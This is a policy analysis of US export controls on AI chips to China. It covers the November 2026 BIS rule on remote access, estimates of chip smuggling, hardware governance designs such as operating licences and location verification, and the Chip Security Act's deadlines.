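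Egan and Heim are right that renting chips is safer than selling the same number, provided someone is willing to end the rental, but renting still gives China more compute than supplying no chips at all. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), a letter from another CNAS researcher, warns that American cloud companies could be supplying the one thing China's AI industry lacks. In Tan's case for waiting, the United States can cut off rented compute quickly in a crisis, but only once, and doing it early would give China more reason to build its own chips.

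### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, American export law put almost no limit on renting computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives, would give BIS explicit power over cloud services. BIS acted without the Act by regulating the chips that go into foreign data centres.

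The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send AI chips to a data centre if the sender knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The same applies to companies with a parent company headquartered in one of those places. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, so it would cover Tencent's chips in Japan. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its operator needs a licence then.

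A significant volume is more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations and about one year for 10²⁵, the EU's threshold. The limit is therefore strict for training. If they perform like B200s, INF Tech's chips would total about seven times the limit and Tencent's about 45 times.

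The rule may do less to stop Chinese companies from running models they have already trained. Training one large model requires thousands of closely linked chips, but separate groups of a few hundred can each answer users' questions. A company could therefore rent chips at many unconnected sites and stay below the limit at each. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed. An operator that cannot see its customers' code will find it hard to confirm that the exempted chips run only recommender systems.

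To prevent diversion, a separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, but they still need the other licence if they rent large volumes to Chinese customers.

The rule is closer to Egan and Heim's proposal than it first appears. BIS will consider licences for large rentals case by case, even for chips such as the B200 that it would not normally allow companies to sell to China. Renting chips inside the United States also seems to remain legal, because those chips have not been exported. Before the rule came out, Tan warned that blocking only rentals abroad would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American data centres, where Washington has the most control. That shift would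 be close to what Egan and Heim wanted, but the rule does not require American providers to screen those customers or give the government a way to end their contracts.

Enforcement abroad depends on operators knowing who their customers are, but Chinese companies can rent through shell companies in other countries. BIS already struggles to check where physical chips go. Data centres that were above the limit when the rule came out have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

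## Security features built into AI chips

An export licence names a buyer and a destination, but the government that issues it has few ways to check where the chips go afterwards. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

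Grunewald and Fist estimated the number of these chips, which nobody has counted directly, by extrapolating from known cases with a probabilistic model that allows for unreliable reports. In one case, a smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. In another, Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

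In October 2023 the same two researchers gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so their median has since risen about elevenfold. The width of the range matters because a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 H100s but about 21 days on 140,000. Grunewald and Fist put the smuggled share of the training compute that China acquired in 2024 at 1 to 40 per cent, with a median of 10 per cent. Their total includes Huawei's chips and legally imported H20s, but not rented compute.

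Officials can do little to narrow the range. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators were also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that media reports have linked to possible chip diversion. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still looking into it (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He did not estimate the scale of smuggling.

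### A chip that needs a licence to run

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed moving part of the enforcement into the hardware. Their design centres on a hardened security module that every high-performance data-centre chip would contain.

The manufacturer signs each version of the firmware with a cryptographic key, a secret number used to produce a signature that others cannot forge. The module checks the signature and the version, and blocks the chip from operating if either is wrong. This prevents an owner from continuing to run an old version with a known security flaw.

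With **remote attestation**, a chip signs a statement about itself and the software it is running, and someone elsewhere can verify the signature. This relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that shields its contents from the rest of the system. A developer could use attestation to prove how much compute a training run took without handing over the model or the data.

An AI chip can be built to run only with a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If officials learn that a buyer obtained chips illegally, they can refuse the next renewal, and the chips stop working when the current licence expires. With 90-day licences, for example, a smuggled chip could run for up to 90 days after its discovery. A shorter licence would shorten that period but make honest owners more vulnerable to a delayed renewal.

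Much of this technology is already in commercial use. Apple uses on-chip features to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the hardware, such as a government or company that has bought smuggled chips.

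CNAS therefore distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In the first, the chip's owner has little intention of cheating. In the second, the owner would cheat only if it expected to escape detection, and in the third, it does not care about being caught. Early licences delivered by firmware update could add some protection in the short term for exports to places where the risk of diversion is high. The next step would be tamper-evident chips, which are permanently marked by any interference. These may be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Chips that nobody can inspect need to be tamper-proof, which is harder to achieve.

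China falls into the hardest category because American officials can do little there. Tamper-evident chips could help in Malaysia or Singapore if the authorities allowed inspections, but they won't deter tampering in Chinese data centres if inspectors never see the chips.

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could close the remaining gaps with 18 months to four years of serious technical work. To get them to start, the Commerce Department would offer "advance export market commitments", which are binding promises of market access for companies that build specified features. For instance, it could promise not to extend controls to new countries, or to treat lower-risk customers in China more leniently.

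This trades looser chip controls for better on-chip mechanisms, and its value depends on the US government still having market access to offer. The January 2026 rule that made H200 sales possible used up some of that access.

### Limiting how chips work together

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Heim and colleagues, describes two designs. The first, offline licensing, resembles the CNAS operating licence. The owner loads a licence onto the chip as a file, so the chip can stay disconnected from the internet, which matters to companies and governments with sensitive data. Each licence covers a limited amount of use, after which the owner must request another.

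The second design limits what a buyer can do with chips that work normally. Chips would exchange data at full speed only with the other members of a fixed set, and connections outside the set would be slow. This would make it hard for a buyer to combine many small sets into one cluster for training a large model. A set of 256 H100s, a size chosen only for illustration, would take about 31 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent of peak speed.

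A fixed set doesn't require a regulator to keep issuing licences, and nobody can use it to turn off a customer's chips. But like the November 2026 limit on rentals, it does little to stop a company from running finished models. It would also become less effective if developers learned to train large models with less communication between groups of chips.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

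Location verification asks much less of the hardware. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way:

**5 milliseconds × 300 km per millisecond = 1,500 km**

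If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. In practice it is probably within 1,000 kilometres, because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Slow equipment or a busy network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The server is locating whatever device holds the chip's key, so the result is reliable only if the key stays secret.

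That precision is enough in some places. No part of mainland China lies within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China. Ruling out China for a chip in northern Vietnam would require a much closer server and a much faster reply. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travelling at the speed of light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds.

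Grunewald and Fist recommend that chip designers add this feature in software and that BIS make periodic proof of location a condition of importing chips. This would deter diversion and give officials data they now lack. If a batch of chips stopped responding, officials could use the serial numbers to trace the exporter and the buyer. They would have to investigate each case, because a broken server or a network fault can also stop chips from responding.

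A location check cannot detect remote access. A chip in Malaysia reports its location correctly whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company is renting it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programme. It will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines signal delay with data that servers report about their own operation, and that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin, Voltgrid News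 reported.

The requirement also applies to the customers that Nvidia knows about. It can reveal that chips have left a registered data centre, but chips that went to China through a reseller years ago will not start reporting their location.

### Heim's order of design

Heim worked on the RAND designs but is more cautious about them than many of their supporters. In a 2024 blog post on the limits of hardware-enabled mechanisms, he wrote that enthusiasm for them "should be tempered". He argued that designers should begin with a threat, decide what assurance would address it, and only then choose a mechanism. A designer who starts with a promising feature can easily end up with a chip that protects against the wrong threat.

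Applied to the designs above, Heim's order gives different answers for different threats:

| Threat | Assurance needed | Possible mechanism | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre in an approved country resells its chips to China | The chips are still where the licence allows | Location check | Renting the chips to Chinese companies |
| A buyer combines many permitted chips to train a large model | The chips cannot work as one cluster | Fixed set | Running finished models |
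| A buyer holds smuggled chips and ignores all demands | The chips will stop working | Operating licence on a tamper-proof chip | Using older chips without the feature |

The location check is the weakest of these mechanisms, but it addresses a threat that Grunewald and Fist have documented, and Nvidia already has a working version. An operating licence would do far more, but only if it withstood attack by an owner with time, money and physical possession of the chip. Heim's order also allows for ordinary measures, such as more export control officers, who might provide the same assurance sooner if the threat is a dishonest reseller.

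### Kill switches and back doors

Nvidia objected to the stronger features in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them to get in. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's security.

CNAS had already addressed part of this objection, arguing that governance features need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. That is a good reply for attestation and location checks, because the owner knows about them and they reveal only a narrow fact.

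That argument is less convincing for operating licences. A chip that stops working when someone declines to renew its licence has an off switch, even if the contract discloses it. Anyone who controlled the renewals, or stole that control, could shut down many data centres at once. Foreign customers would also have to trust the US government not to use renewals as leverage in an unrelated dispute. CNAS warns that broad export controls could drive buyers towards supply chains without American companies, and a remote off switch could have the same effect.

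### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections at the buyer's site, statements from companies about where their chips are, or signals from the chips themselves, and any one of these would be enough.

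The bill sets the following deadlines, shown here as if it became law in December 2026:

| Step | Deadline in the March 2026 text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Require companies to report failed checks and tampering | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | December 2028 |
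| Require stronger mechanisms, if the department chooses to | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The original bill allowed 180 days for each of the first two steps and one year for the assessment. It also obliged the department to require any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, while the later text only allows it to. Rehman objects to the slower timetable and to inspections that must be "periodic" but not random, since a data centre that knows the date can prepare. The March text also lets the department choose whether to record each exported chip's location and user. CNAS considers ownership tracking necessary for on-chip mechanisms to work, so this option may matter more than its place in the bill suggests.

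The industry disputes whether the technology exists. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays a different account, which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, gave MIT Technology Review. Foster said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

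Foster supports the bill and was describing a private conversation, so his word alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's announcement two and a half weeks later is better evidence, because a company cannot easily require its customers to use a tool that does not work. The announcement suggests that tracking by signal delay is feasible, at least when data centres cooperate. It does not show that anyone can yet make a tamper-proof chip, and the March text leaves such features to the later assessment. Inspections and company statements need no new technology.

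In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence authorisation act, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines and the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval negotiators needed to attach all three, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and the Chip Security Act was not law.

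### When China makes its own chips

The United States can legally require Nvidia to put a security module in its chips, but it can't impose that requirement on chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes. CNAS's plan is workable because only a few allied countries would have to agree on the features. That advantage will shrink if Ansari is right that the supply chain is becoming less concentrated.

Neither argument mentions equipment controls as the remedy, but the connection follows from both. The share of China's compute that a security feature can reach is:

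**chips with the feature ÷ all chips available to Chinese users**

Suppose Chinese companies have 10 units of compute, of which 6 come from foreign chips with an operating licence, 2 from older foreign chips without one and 2 from Chinese chips. Refusing to renew the licences would remove 60 per cent of the total. If Chinese fabs then raised their contribution from 2 units to 10, the same refusal would remove only a third. The security features would work as before, but Chinese companies would rely less on the chips that contain them. Controls on chipmaking equipment slow this shift by slowing the growth of Chinese chip production.

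The time needed to replace old chips makes this more important. If leading firms started serious work at the end of 2026 and CNAS's estimate held, the first tamper-proof chips would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. At the replacement rate Egan and Heim assume, most chips in use might not be tamper-proof until between 2031 and 2034. China's fabs make a small fraction of what American companies do, but they would have most of a decade to expand.

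An off switch could also speed up that expansion. If Washington can disable Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies have a reason to choose slower Huawei chips instead. The weaker and scarcer Huawei's chips are, the more computing power those companies give up by choosing them, and the chips' quality and supply depend heavily on which machines SMIC can buy and keep running. Location checks in third countries are less likely to cause this problem, because they guard against the diversion of American chips and don't require Chinese buyers to accept them. But they also matter less once Chinese companies can get enough compute at home to stop paying smugglers.
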